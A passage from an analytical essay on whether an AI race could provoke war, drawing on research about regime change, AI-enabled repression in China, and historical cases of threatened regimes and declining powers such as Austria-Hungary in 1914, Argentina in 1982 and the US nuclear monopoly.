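Most of the operations did not stay secret, according to War on the Rocks (2019). Rovner and colleagues report that governments that survived an attempt were considerably more likely to end up in a military dispute with the United States. A clumsy AI influence campaign could therefore fail to threaten the Party but still make war more likely by convincing its leaders that Washington wanted to remove them from power.

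These numbers come from a time when every operation needed human agents, and a spy service could recruit only so many. AI could run thousands of small operations cheaply, though not necessarily well. The old operations usually failed because the target had loyal soldiers and police, and sending more messages would not change that.

### Ordering the leaders out

Instead of using persuasion, Washington could threaten to use force unless China's leaders resigned. Downes and O'Rourke find that such threats have worked only against tiny states that a great power could easily invade. Stalin removed the governments of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania this way in 1940. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi both refused to step down, although they faced a vastly stronger opponent. Leaders who expect prison or death if they resign have little to lose by refusing.

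Two recent cases point in different directions. Downes and O'Rourke predicted in 2025 that an attempt to overthrow Maduro would end badly. The United States then removed him, though it may not have changed the regime. An opinion piece listed on the website of the think tank Defense Priorities complains that Washington got Venezuela's oil without bringing Venezuelans democracy. In Iran, American and Israeli attacks killed senior commanders at an extraordinary rate, but a former CIA officer warns in the Financial Times' *Regime change in Iran is much harder than the US thinks* that killing commanders is not the same as political change. After 26 years in operations, he sees no "silver bullet", least of all in covert action.

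The United States could credibly coerce China only if it could first prevent nuclear retaliation, and a lead of a few months would not be enough for that. If it gained that ability, the Communist Party would face demands that censorship could not block. Coercion is therefore a small part of the danger to Party rule at present, but it would become the largest part if a disarming strike became possible.

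### How AI helps the Party

AI also gives one-party governments new ways to stay in power. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. Weather that usually brought people out to protest had less effect in places with more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts also developed more new software, including for ordinary customers, so spending on political control helped to pay for innovation.

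That study used data from the 2010s, before chatbots. Cameras can recognise faces at a protest, and language models can read what people write beforehand and pick out the few trying to organise something. Chinese rules also shape what the country's chatbots say. According to Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics*, companies have to promote "core socialist values" and prevent content that encourages subversion. War on the Rocks describes a standard under which developers check 4,000 items from each collection of training data and reject the collection if more than 5 per cent are "illegal and negative". Developers must also suspend users who repeatedly try to get forbidden answers.

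Wang (2026) warns in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that people abroad who adopt Chinese models also get these controls. Within China, the controls mean that hundreds of millions of people can have a helpful assistant that omits what the Party wants omitted. Chen and Yang's results suggest that most of them would not look for an uncensored one.

The larger change may be in who carries out repression. Anthropic argues that dictators have always depended on people to enforce their orders and that AI could remove this dependence. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the Tiananmen protesters. The Party found other commanders, but it might have lost power if enough of them had also refused. Robot police would carry out such orders, and Aschenbrenner thinks they could eliminate the risk of coups and popular revolts.

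Anthropic and Aschenbrenner both have a reason to stress this danger, since they want the United States to stay ahead. Nobody has built a robot police force yet. The political scientist Rory Truex, introducing an interview with Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, notes that others hope chatbots will undermine dictatorships instead (Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*). For now, the evidence that AI helps governments control people is stronger, because researchers have measured this inside China, while the evidence that chatbots can persuade people comes mostly from Britain.

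### A worse AI on home ground

Chinese AI could probably protect the Party against persuasion by better American AI. The AI in the British experiments won through speed and volume, and a Chinese model seven months behind can also write 300 words in a second. It would also have far more conversations with Chinese users than an American model could. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how often people meet a message varies much more than how persuasive each message is, so a Chinese chatbot on every phone should have more influence than a better American one blocked by the firewall.

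The Party has other advantages at home. Censors who can delete a foreign chatbot's post or find the person who shared it do not have to rebut it. They can also link accounts to phone numbers and real names, which gives their AI information that the attacker's lacks. An American AI that wrote like an ordinary resident of Chengdu might fool a reader, but it would still need an account that looked genuine to the authorities.

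Hacking is a harder problem, because the better AI might win outright. An American AI that got into the Party's surveillance system could publish the files, delete the records of dissidents or plant evidence against loyal officials. The Party would be more exposed the more it relied on machines. A police force of obedient robots would protect it from another General Xu, but the robots might also obey anyone who took control of them. The Party could reduce this risk by keeping its systems separate and leaving people in charge of the most important ones, but it would then have to keep some of the human enforcers that AI was supposed to replace.

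Censorship may also weaken the Party's AI. Citizens who know that an AI reads their messages learn to hide what they think, so the AI has less honest data to learn from. It could then give leaders a very detailed but misleading picture of public opinion.

### From a nuisance to a threat

On present evidence, a more persuasive foreign chatbot would be a nuisance to the Party. It would reach a small minority, its effects would fade without continued contact, and most of the people it convinced would probably keep quiet or move abroad. Leaks and forged messages would cause scandals, but the Party has survived many before.

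The danger would be much greater in a crisis. Suppose the economy had collapsed, or China had just lost a war over Taiwan, and senior leaders were already fighting over who should succeed Xi. A foreign AI that could reach tens of millions of people every day might help separate protests coordinate, while a hacking campaign disabled surveillance and spread word among wavering generals that others had already changed sides. To bring down the Party, these efforts would have to make enough commanders hesitate at the same time, but they wouldn't have to win over the average citizen. The crisis itself would be the main reason the commanders hesitated.

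In this scenario, an American lead matters much more for hacking than for persuasion. Destroying a data centre would do little to stop persuasion, because models that can out-argue champion debaters already exist and companies can run them almost anywhere. For persuasion, then, *s* in the earlier inequality, the chance that an attack removes the threat, is close to zero. The Party would do better to spend the money on censors, police and economic growth. An attack could make more sense against a project that seemed likely to produce an AI able to take over the Party's own systems, though Chinese leaders would have to recognise the project before it succeeded.

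Chinese leaders may not separate the two so clearly, since Party doctrine treats hostile ideas as a matter of national security. Fear of subversion has led other governments into wars, sometimes when their rivals were doing very little to subvert them.

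## When threats to a regime have led to war

Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia in 1914 largely because its rulers blamed Serbs for stirring up the empire's Slav subjects. Many people believe Argentina's generals invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 to distract Argentines from a failing economy. Some leaders keep fighting a losing war because they expect prison or death if they make peace. These three motives lead to different behaviour, though writers often merge them into a single argument that threatened regimes start wars.

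A government that wants to destroy a foreign source of subversion has to attack that source, and it might do so even while it is popular at home. A government that wants to distract its public can attack almost any weak enemy, but it needs a public war at a time of unrest. A leader who gambles on victory must expect a fate at home so bad that losing the war would hardly make it worse. Of these motives, only the fear of subversion gives a government much reason to sabotage an AI project in secret, because a secret attack can't distract the public or earn a leader credit for a victory.

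### What leaders risk by losing

Losing power is far more dangerous for some leaders than for others. The political scientists Hein Goemans, Kristian Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza built a database called Archigos, which records how national leaders since 1875 left office and what happened to them soon afterwards. Fewer than one in ten of those who left by the normal rules, for example by losing an election, suffered exile, prison or death, compared with about four in five of those removed by a coup, a revolt or other irregular means. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans, 2008) criticises earlier research for assuming that leaders simply want to stay in office, when how they leave greatly affects what happens to them next.

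In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) had already used this idea to explain why some wars drag on. A dictator who can crush his opponents may stay in office after a modest defeat. A democratic leader will probably lose office but stay free. The leader of a mixed regime, which represses some opponents but too few to be safe, risks prison or death after even a modest defeat. Suppose each leader is losing a war and can either accept a modest defeat now or fight on, with a 20 per cent chance of victory and an 80 per cent chance of disaster. On an invented scale of harm to the leader, losing office counts as 20, and losing office followed by prison or execution counts as 100.

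| Regime | Cost to the leader of a modest defeat now | Expected cost of fighting on | Better choice for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 0 | 80 | Settle |
| Democracy | 20 | 80 | Settle |
| Mixed regime | 100 | 80 | Fight on |

The leader of a mixed regime fights on with poor odds because a disastrous defeat would not make his fate worse. Goemans's main example is the First World War. He thinks Germany's rulers demanded better peace terms as their prospects got worse.

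Starting a war is a different decision, because a leader at peace may still escape punishment. The University of Rochester's *Leaders and Conflict*, which summarises Goemans's research, reports that leaders who lose a war are significantly more likely to suffer exile, jail or death than if they had not fought. Goemans therefore rejects the usual assumption, in research on wars started as a distraction, that leaders about to lose office have nothing more to lose from a failed war. War is a tempting gamble only for leaders who already expect such punishment.

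Chiozza and Goemans (2011) tested whether leaders' risk of losing office affects whether they start international conflicts, using more than 80 years of data beginning in 1919. They estimated the risk of losing office normally and the risk of forcible removal separately, with a statistical model that allows for unmeasured reasons why some countries are harder to govern. Leaders who were likely to be removed by force were more likely to start a conflict, while those who were likely to lose office normally were not, and had good reason to avoid one. If the two risks have opposite effects, studies that combine them will get unclear results.

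This does not prove that frightened leaders were gambling. Chiozza and Goemans also studied Central America between 1848 and 1918, where presidents regularly faced exiled rivals who were raising men and money in a neighbouring country. A president who attacked that country might have been trying to stop the plot. A hostile neighbour can make both a coup and a war more likely, and in the statistics this looks much the same as a gamble.

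An earlier paper by the same pair, *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders* (2004), found that war does not necessarily leave the leaders who fight it worse off, even though, in Fearon's model, their countries would always do better with a deal. Alexandre Debs and Goemans built on this finding in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), with a bargaining model in which leaders concede more to avoid a war if the outcome has little effect on how long they stay in power and if losing power would not hurt them much. Democratic leaders usually meet both conditions. Debs and Goemans report that the model also correctly predicts which kinds of dictatorship get into more wars.

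Jessica Weeks offers a rather different explanation in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), which compares the conflicts that different types of government started between 1946 and 1999. Civilian dictatorships in which senior officials could remove the leader were no more aggressive than democracies. Military juntas were more aggressive, and so were regimes in which one man controlled appointments and the security services. Weeks thinks one reason such men start more conflicts is that nobody around them can punish them for a mistake. So some dictators may start wars because they feel safe, rather than as a desperate gamble. The same man could have both motives if he feared a revolution but not his colleagues.

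The conflicts in these statistics include many threats and border clashes, so the statistics are reasonable evidence of which leaders start disputes but much weaker evidence of which would risk a war between great powers.

### Argentina and the theory of distraction

Foreign wars can make a leader more popular. Vladimir Putin's approval rating, according to the Russian pollster Levada, rose from 65 per cent in January 2014 to more than 80 per cent after he annexed Crimea. It is much harder to show that leaders start wars for this reason. Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, notes that two decades of statistical tests had produced mixed and often contradictory results. He therefore examined two cases that should easily fit the theory, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974, and found little evidence in either that leaders went to war to distract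 the public from problems at home.

Turkey invaded Cyprus five days after Greece's military rulers backed a coup there that might have united the island with Greece, so it had an obvious reason to act when it did. Argentina is the more interesting case because it is so widely cited. A military junta had ruled the country since 1976 and had killed thousands of its opponents. By early 1982 the economy was shrinking and the unions were protesting again. The biggest demonstration came on 30 March, and Argentine troops landed on the Falklands three days later. *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands* (2006), by Amy Oakes, defends the traditional view that the junta invaded to distract from unrest at home. Oakes argues that governments can also respond to unrest with reform or repression, but that Argentina's government had too little money for either to be attractive.

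Argentina's junta had been planning to invade the Falklands since December 1981, and it gave the final order on 26 March 1982, before the big demonstration against it on 30 March. It had meant to invade later in the year, which would have suited it much better, because Britain was about to retire its only patrol ship in the area and had agreed to sell one of its aircraft carriers. It moved the invasion forward because of a quarrel over South Georgia, another British island, where Argentine scrap-metal workers had landed and raised their country's flag. Britain sent a ship, and the junta believed a nuclear-powered submarine was on its way too. If the generals waited, Britain might be able to stop a landing.

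Arquilla and Rasmussen also doubt that Argentina's junta needed a distraction, since it had already crushed most of organised society. In *The Origins of the South Atlantic War*, they describe its decision as a fairly clear-headed calculation that Argentina had a reasonable chance of winning.

The best new evidence comes from the Rattenbach Commission, which investigated the Falklands War for the Argentine government in 1982 and 1983. It questioned the junta's three members and hundreds of other officials in secret and under oath, and its chairman asked them whether they had wanted a distraction. The government released the files in 2012. Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino (2019), in *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?*, conclude from the files that the distraction theory is wrong, and so is the popular view that the generals simply misjudged how Britain would react. They think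 Argentina's leaders were taking risks to reverse a long decline relative to their neighbours, and that the islands became a focus because Argentines had never accepted losing them. The junta also made its decision in a very small group, without diplomats or intelligence agencies who might have talked it out of invading.

This testimony is suspect because the witnesses had just lost a war and had every reason to deny that they had started it to save themselves. Schenoni and colleagues reply that the investigators checked the statements against one another, but the officers could all have given the same excuse. The timing of the order is more convincing, since nobody could have invented it afterwards. Explanations based on a sense of loss also have a weakness, as Levy pointed out, because a historian can usually find some loss to fit the decision.

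Unrest at home may have made Argentina's junta more willing to invade the Falklands, but it probably was not the main reason for the invasion. Leopoldo Galtieri, the junta's leader, lost power within days of the defeat, and a military court later sentenced him to 12 years in prison for his conduct of the war.

### Attacking the source

The evidence that governments fight to stop subversion is stronger. In *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2010), John Owen collected more than 200 cases from the past five centuries in which one state used force to promote or preserve a form of government in another. He argues that rulers do this most when people in several countries are divided over the same ideology, because a revolution abroad then encourages their own opponents. Stephen Walt's *Revolution and War* (1996) argues that the fear is usually exaggerated. After a revolution, the new rulers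 expect it to spread and their neighbours are afraid that it will. The revolutionary state also looks weak, so its neighbours think they can deal with it easily. Walt believes they are generally wrong about both, because revolutions rarely spread and are hard to reverse from outside.

In 1914 **Austria-Hungary** ruled about seven million South Slavs, and Serbia, a neighbouring independent Slav kingdom, had greatly enlarged its territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913. On 28 June a young Bosnian Serb killed Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne, with a pistol that officers in Serbian military intelligence had helped to supply. The minutes of a ministerial council on 7 July show that every minister except the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, favoured war. The ultimatum to Serbia demanded that it suppress hostile propaganda and let Austrian officials help put down the subversive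 movement in Serbia. Ten days before the ultimatum, Vienna's own investigator had reported that he could not show that the Serbian government was involved in the murder.

Austria's leaders also thought that if they let the murder pass, neither their enemies nor their German allies would treat them as a great power again. They believed that Serbia and its protector, Russia, were getting stronger, and that sympathy over the murder would fade. They expected to beat Serbia easily and hoped that Germany's promise of support would keep Russia out. The war destroyed their empire within four and a half years.

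**Iraq in 1980** had a mostly Sunni leadership and a Shia majority. After the Iranian revolution of 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini called on Iraqis to overthrow Saddam Hussein. In April 1980 Shia militants tried to kill Saddam's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz. Saddam executed Iraq's leading Shia activist, Muhammad Baqir al-Sadr, and deported tens of thousands of Shias to Iran. He invaded Iran in September.

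Historians know more than usual about Saddam's decision to invade Iran because American forces captured records of his private meetings after 2003. Hal Brands used these records in *Why Did Saddam Invade Iran?* (2011) and found that Saddam acted from both fear and ambition. He worried about Iranian subversion, but he also wanted to regain the Shatt al-Arab waterway and lead the Arab world. Chad Nelson, in *Revolution and War: Saddam's Decision to Invade Iran* (2018), gives more weight to the fear that the revolution would spread. Both motives were reasons to attack soon, before Iran recovered its strength. Iran had purged its officers and lost its supply of American spare parts, and Iraqi military intelligence reported in July 1980 that Iran could neither launch a large offensive nor defend itself on a large scale. The war lasted eight years and helped Khomeini consolidate his power.

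**Russia in 2014 and 2022** is harder to judge because the archives are closed. Putin has long treated uprisings against friendly governments as American operations, and he accused Hillary Clinton of encouraging the protests against him in Moscow in 2011. In February 2014, protesters in Kyiv drove out Ukraine's pro-Russian president, Viktor Yanukovych. Putin later said he decided early the next morning to take Crimea. Robert Person and Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, argue in *What Putin Fears Most* (2022) that a successful democracy in Ukraine threatened Putin's rule by setting an example for Russians.

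Putin also had military reasons. The Russian navy's main base on the Black Sea is in Crimea, and the political scientist Daniel Treisman thinks fear of losing it prompted an improvised decision to annex the peninsula in 2014. Before the 2022 invasion, Moscow demanded that NATO pull its forces back to where they had been in 1997, which had little to do with Ukrainian democracy. Putin had also written in 2021 that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. The attempt to seize Kyiv and replace its government would have served all of these aims, so we cannot infer from it which mattered most.

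The evidence counts against the idea that Putin invaded Ukraine in 2022 to distract Russians from trouble at home or as a desperate gamble to stay in power. His approval rating was about 70 per cent, his best-known opponent, Alexei Navalny, was in prison, and Russia faced no uprising. If he feared for his regime, the danger was years away.

A government that fears subversion by a much stronger country may attack a weaker one that it sees as the stronger country's tool. Russia attacked Ukraine, although Putin thought it was Washington that was plotting against his regime. Austria-Hungary similarly attacked Serbia and hoped not to fight Russia. By analogy, a government that feared a rival's AI might look for a weaker target, such as a country that supplied the rival with chips.

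### Iran under attack

Iran shows how a threatened regime behaves once another state has started the war. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for 12 days, killing generals and nuclear scientists, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, urged Iranians to rise up. President Trump said he knew where Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, was hiding but would not kill him "for now". Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel but responded to the United States with restraint, giving warning before it fired 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed within a day.

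The uprising of January 2026 threatened the regime more directly. The government cut off the internet, and its security forces killed thousands of people. The government did not start a war abroad, which is some evidence against the idea that leaders in trouble at home tend to do so.

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Khamenei, and Trump told Iranians to take over their government. Iran had held back before, but this time it fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and other targets in the Gulf states, and nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. Senior clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him.

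The difference fits the idea that leaders take larger risks when restraint can no longer save them. In 2025 Iran's leaders could expect to keep power if the bombing stopped, whereas in 2026 their enemies were openly trying to remove them. But they may also have concluded that their restraint in 2025 had invited the second attack. Because Iran was attacked first both times, its behaviour is better evidence of how a frightened regime retaliates than of whether it would attack first.

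### The Soviet Union, which did not fight

The strongest evidence against the thesis is how Soviet leaders behaved between 1989 and 1991. The Soviet Union had invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep communists in power, partly because its leaders feared that unrest would spread to Soviet republics such as Ukraine. When communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany but did not use them to save those governments. Two years later the Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up.

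The Soviet regime used troops at home, killing civilians in Tbilisi in 1989, Baku in 1990 and Vilnius in 1991, just as China's leaders used their army in Beijing. But nobody in Moscow seems to have seriously considered a war with the West to save the regime.

Gorbachev is part of the explanation. He disliked force, and in 1989 he still believed that a reformed socialism would survive, so he did not think he was choosing between war and his own fall. Western governments also made the loss easier to accept. George H. W. Bush avoided gloating over the fall of the Berlin Wall, and West Germany agreed in 1990 to pay 12 billion marks towards bringing the Soviet troops home and housing them. Gorbachev could also expect to live safely after leaving office, as he did until his death in 2022.

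Gorbachev's opponents in Moscow are a better test, because they did think that the regime was about to fall and that foreigners were to blame. In June 1991 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, told a closed session of the Soviet parliament that the CIA was recruiting Soviet citizens to wreck the economy and the government. He and his allies also faced a deadline, since Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty on 20 August that would hand much of Moscow's power to the republics. On 18 August they put Gorbachev under house arrest in Crimea, and the next day they sent tanks into Moscow. The coup collapsed within three days, after commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament. The plotters were desperate enough to gamble, but they gambled on a coup rather than an attack on the United States, which would have killed them without saving the regime.

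Most threatened rulers, like the Soviet leaders and unlike Saddam, do not start wars. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful, but there were only a few dozen wars between states in the same period. In 2011 Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia and Hosni Mubarak of Egypt both fell to mass protests without attacking another country. In 2023 Nicolás Maduro held a referendum on Venezuela's claim to most of Guyana, which looked like the first step towards a war to distract from trouble at home, but he did not invade.

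### A foreign author, a deadline and a beatable opponent

In the cases that ended in an attack, leaders usually believed that foreigners were behind the threat, that waiting would make it harder to deal with, and that they could win.

| Case | Whom the leaders blamed | Why they felt they could not wait | Did the opponent look beatable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary, 1914 | Serbia | Serbia and Russia were growing stronger | Yes, if Russia stayed out | Attacked Serbia |
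| Iraq, 1980 | Iran | Iran's army would recover | Yes | Attacked Iran |
| Argentina, 1982 | Britain, over the islands rather than the unrest | British ships might arrive | Yes, if Britain did not fight back | Seized the islands |
| Russia, 2014 | The United States | Ukraine's new government might evict the navy | Yes, in Crimea | Seized Crimea |
| Russia, 2022 | The United States | Ukraine's ties with NATO were growing | Ukraine yes | Attacked Ukraine |
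| Soviet coup plotters, 1991 | The United States | The treaty of 20 August | No | Attempted a coup at home |

A handful of famous cases cannot show that these conditions are enough for war, or even that all of them are necessary. But the Soviet plotters, who did not start a war, faced a threat with a foreign author and a deadline and lacked only an opponent they could beat, which suggests that the last condition matters a great deal. Leaders also judged very badly whether they could win easily. Apart from the seizure of Crimea, every attack in the table led to a far longer or more damaging war than they expected, and in Austria-Hungary and Argentina the war brought down the regime.

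Hardly any of these governments attacked a nuclear power. Argentina did, but it seized thinly defended islands some 13,000 kilometres from London and expected Britain to negotiate. Iran fired at Israel and the United States only after they had attacked it. None of these governments started a war by striking a nuclear-armed country's homeland out of fear of subversion.

None of these cases is a precedent for a missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre. Sabotage is different, because a government could persuade itself that the owner of a damaged computer cluster would not go to war over it. Argentina's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, wrongly assumed much the same about Britain when he invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982.

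## When loss of primacy has led to war

Leaders who feel safe at home may still go to war over their country's place in the world. Primacy, the position of the strongest state, has several parts, and a country can lose one and keep the others. The strongest state has the highest *rank*, meaning the largest economy and the most powerful forces. It has *influence* over other countries' choices and over the rules of trade and finance. It has *alliances*, because weaker states want its protection. It usually has *freedom from military threat*, because nobody can attack it and expect to win.

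A rival that used AGI to grow much faster would become the world's largest economy, but such a change can go almost unnoticed. Adjusted for price differences, China's economy overtook America's in the mid-2010s, and no crisis followed. Influence tends to shift later than economic rank: the American economy passed Britain's in the 1870s, yet the pound remained the world's leading currency for another half-century. A rival with AGI might gain influence faster if other countries came to depend on its AI.

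Alliances depend more on weapons. Japan probably wouldn't abandon the United States just because China had better software, but it might if it believed Chinese drones could keep the American navy away. So a rival's AGI would threaten a country's rank almost at once, but its alliances and safety only after the rival had turned the AI into military power.

### Who attacks when power shifts?

The main theories of power and decline disagree about which side starts the war. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler set out power transition theory, which holds that the danger comes from a rising state that dislikes the existing international order and has nearly caught up with the country that runs it. A much weaker challenger could not win. Organski and Kugler examined pairs of leading powers since the 1860s and found no major war between clearly unequal powers, or between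 equals when neither was overtaking the other. When one of two equals was overtaking the other, war followed in five cases out of ten. The sample is tiny, and some of the five cases come from the same world war.

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin describes how the strongest state arranges territory, trade and prestige to suit itself, and how its rivals then grow until those arrangements no longer match the balance of power. Gilpin thinks a "hegemonic war" has usually settled who would write the new rules. Either side may start it. A declining leader can cut its commitments instead, but he thinks it will find destroying the rising rival more attractive.

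Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that a rising state should wait, because it will be stronger later. The state that attacks is a declining one that still has strong forces and expects its decline to be deep and unavoidable. If there are several great powers, a state will attack only if it is clearly stronger than each of the others, because it might have to fight them all, but if there are only two, even the weaker one may attack.

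Schub's *Unfair Fights* (2017) uses a bargaining model, as Powell does. It finds that preventive conflict becomes more likely as the initial gap in power widens, because a much stronger state can be surer of winning and expects smaller losses. Unlike Organski and Kugler, Schub does not find that the danger is especially high as states approach equality.

| Theory | Likely attacker | Most dangerous time | In an AI race |
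|---|---|---|---|
| Organski and Kugler | A dissatisfied challenger | As it draws level | China, as it catches up |
| Gilpin | Either side | When the rules no longer match the balance of power | Either country |
| Copeland | The declining state | Before a deep decline, while it can still win | Whichever country expects to be left behind |
| Schub | A much stronger state | While the rising state is still weak | A country with AGI, against one without it |

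AI makes it harder to say which country is declining. China's share of the world economy has grown for four decades, but if the United States were about to develop AGI alone, Chinese leaders might see their country as the declining side. If China then began to catch up, American leaders would be in that position, and the switch could happen within months.

### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

The most famous statistic in this debate comes from *Destined for War* (2017) by Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. He found 16 cases in the last 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. He called this pattern Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta.

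The figure of 75 per cent depends heavily on what counts as a case. Joseph Nye, also at Harvard, pointed out that Britain let Prussia create a powerful German empire without a fight, then went to war with Germany half a century later. This could count as one case or two. Allison also includes Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, although Japan's economy was only about a fifth the size of America's and was not going to overtake it. He may also have missed some peaceful rivalries, because people tend to remember the ones that ended in war. If he missed ten, the rate would be 12 in 26, or 46 per cent.

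Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent chose their cases by looking for economic decline, so they were less likely to miss declines that ended peacefully. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011) they found 18 occasions since 1870 on which a great power fell in the economic rankings and stayed down for at least five years. The country retrenched in 11 to 15 of these, depending on how one reads the ambiguous cases. That is, it cut military spending, gave up distant commitments or persuaded allies to do more. Six of the 15 later regained their rank, while none of the countries that refused to retrench did.

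MacDonald and Parent think that countries cut back more when they decline faster, whereas Copeland expects the steepest declines to cause wars. MacDonald and Parent have the best available evidence on how declining powers usually behave, but it may not apply well to AI. The countries they studied declined over years, so their governments had time to adjust. A government whose rival suddenly developed AGI might not have that time.

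### Germany in 1914 and Britain in the 1890s

Allison treats the First World War as a contest between Britain and a rising Germany. But by 1914 Germany had largely given up trying to match the British navy, and its generals were more worried about Russia. Russia had just approved a plan to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 per cent by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would carry Russian troops to the German border faster.

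Germany's war plan relied on beating France in about six weeks, before the slow Russian army was ready, so faster Russian mobilisation would wreck it. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign minister, wrote after the war that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would be too strong in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it still had a chance. Historians still disagree about whether Germany's leaders wanted a war in 1914 or only accepted the risk of one.

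Germany fits Copeland's theory well, since it had the best army in Europe and expected to lose that advantage. But it is a much weaker example of a war over rank. Moltke was in a hurry because he feared Germany would soon be unable to defend itself on two fronts. If Russia's economy had been about to overtake Germany's but the Russian army had remained slow to mobilize, he would have had no reason to hurry.

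Britain gave way to the growing United States without going to war. In 1895 the United States demanded that Britain accept arbitration over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, and claimed to be practically sovereign in the Americas. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, at first refused, but his cabinet gave in. In 1901 Britain agreed that the United States alone could build and control a canal across Central America, and it soon reduced its naval forces in the region.

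In 1902 Salisbury wrote that America was bound to pull ahead of Britain. He thought Britain might have reduced its power to a manageable level by intervening in the American Civil War, but would not get a second chance. By 1902 a preventive war would have been hopeless, because Britain could not defend Canada against an American invasion, imported much of its food from the United States, and had to guard against France, Russia and Germany closer to home.

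Britain lost rank and most of its influence in the Americas to the United States, but the United States later became its most important ally. An ocean separated the two countries, and the American navy did not threaten the British Isles. British leaders also found the Americans easier to trust because the two countries shared a language and many political ideas. An ocean also separates China and the United States, but they lack that trust.

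### Would a nuclear power risk war for influence?

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is more troubling because it suggests that a government may risk nuclear war even when less than its survival is at stake. Copeland uses the crisis to illustrate his theory, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites it as evidence that a nuclear power might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

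After American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that the missiles did not change the strategic balance at all. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. Kennedy later said that the missiles would have appeared to change the balance, and that appearances contribute to reality. He worried about how allies and enemies would see the United States if it did nothing, a concern mostly about influence and alliances.

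Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even, well above the 20 per cent risk that a loss of primacy could justify on the invented scale used earlier. So either he valued American standing more highly than it is valued on that scale, or he was exaggerating the danger. But he chose a naval blockade, which was less dangerous than an air strike on the missiles, and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

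### Losing a monopoly on the bomb

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Several prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. The monopoly gave the Americans a strong reason to attack early, but they held back, and not only because of moral objections.

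One reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while only it had atomic bombs was that it had too few to win quickly, with perhaps 50 in the middle of 1948. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon considered a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry and kill up to 2.7 million people, but would neither make the country surrender nor stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore retaliate on a huge scale without nuclear weapons.

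The Americans also thought they had more time. A month before the first Soviet nuclear test, the CIA considered 1953 the most likely date for it. Some of the loudest calls for war came only after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, proposed that Americans become "aggressors for peace", and the government disowned his speech.

In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear program. Matthew Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants on the mainland. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would take part in an attack or tolerate one. Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study in 1964 then argued that a Chinese bomb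 would not change the balance much, because the United States would stay far ahead. In September President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one a month later.

The Soviet Union came closer to attacking China in 1969. Soviet and Chinese soldiers had fought over an island in the Ussuri river in March, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites. China had tested a hydrogen bomb two years earlier but had few ways to deliver one. China's leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing in October. They also agreed to border talks. The attack never came, and the Soviet Union may have threatened it mainly to get China to negotiate.

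### The programmes that were bombed

Israel has been far more willing to use force. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. In September 2007 it bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at al-Kibar. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had asked George W. Bush to destroy the reactor, but Bush refused because, as he later wrote, bombing a country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel said nothing in public afterwards, partly so that Syria's president could avoid retaliating.

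The strike on Osiraq may have backfired. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had been drifting towards a bomb without a firm decision to build one, and that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a much larger secret programme. According to Fuhrmann, American bombers missed some of Iraq's nuclear sites during the Gulf War ten years later because Washington did not know they existed. Syria, however, does not seem to have tried again.

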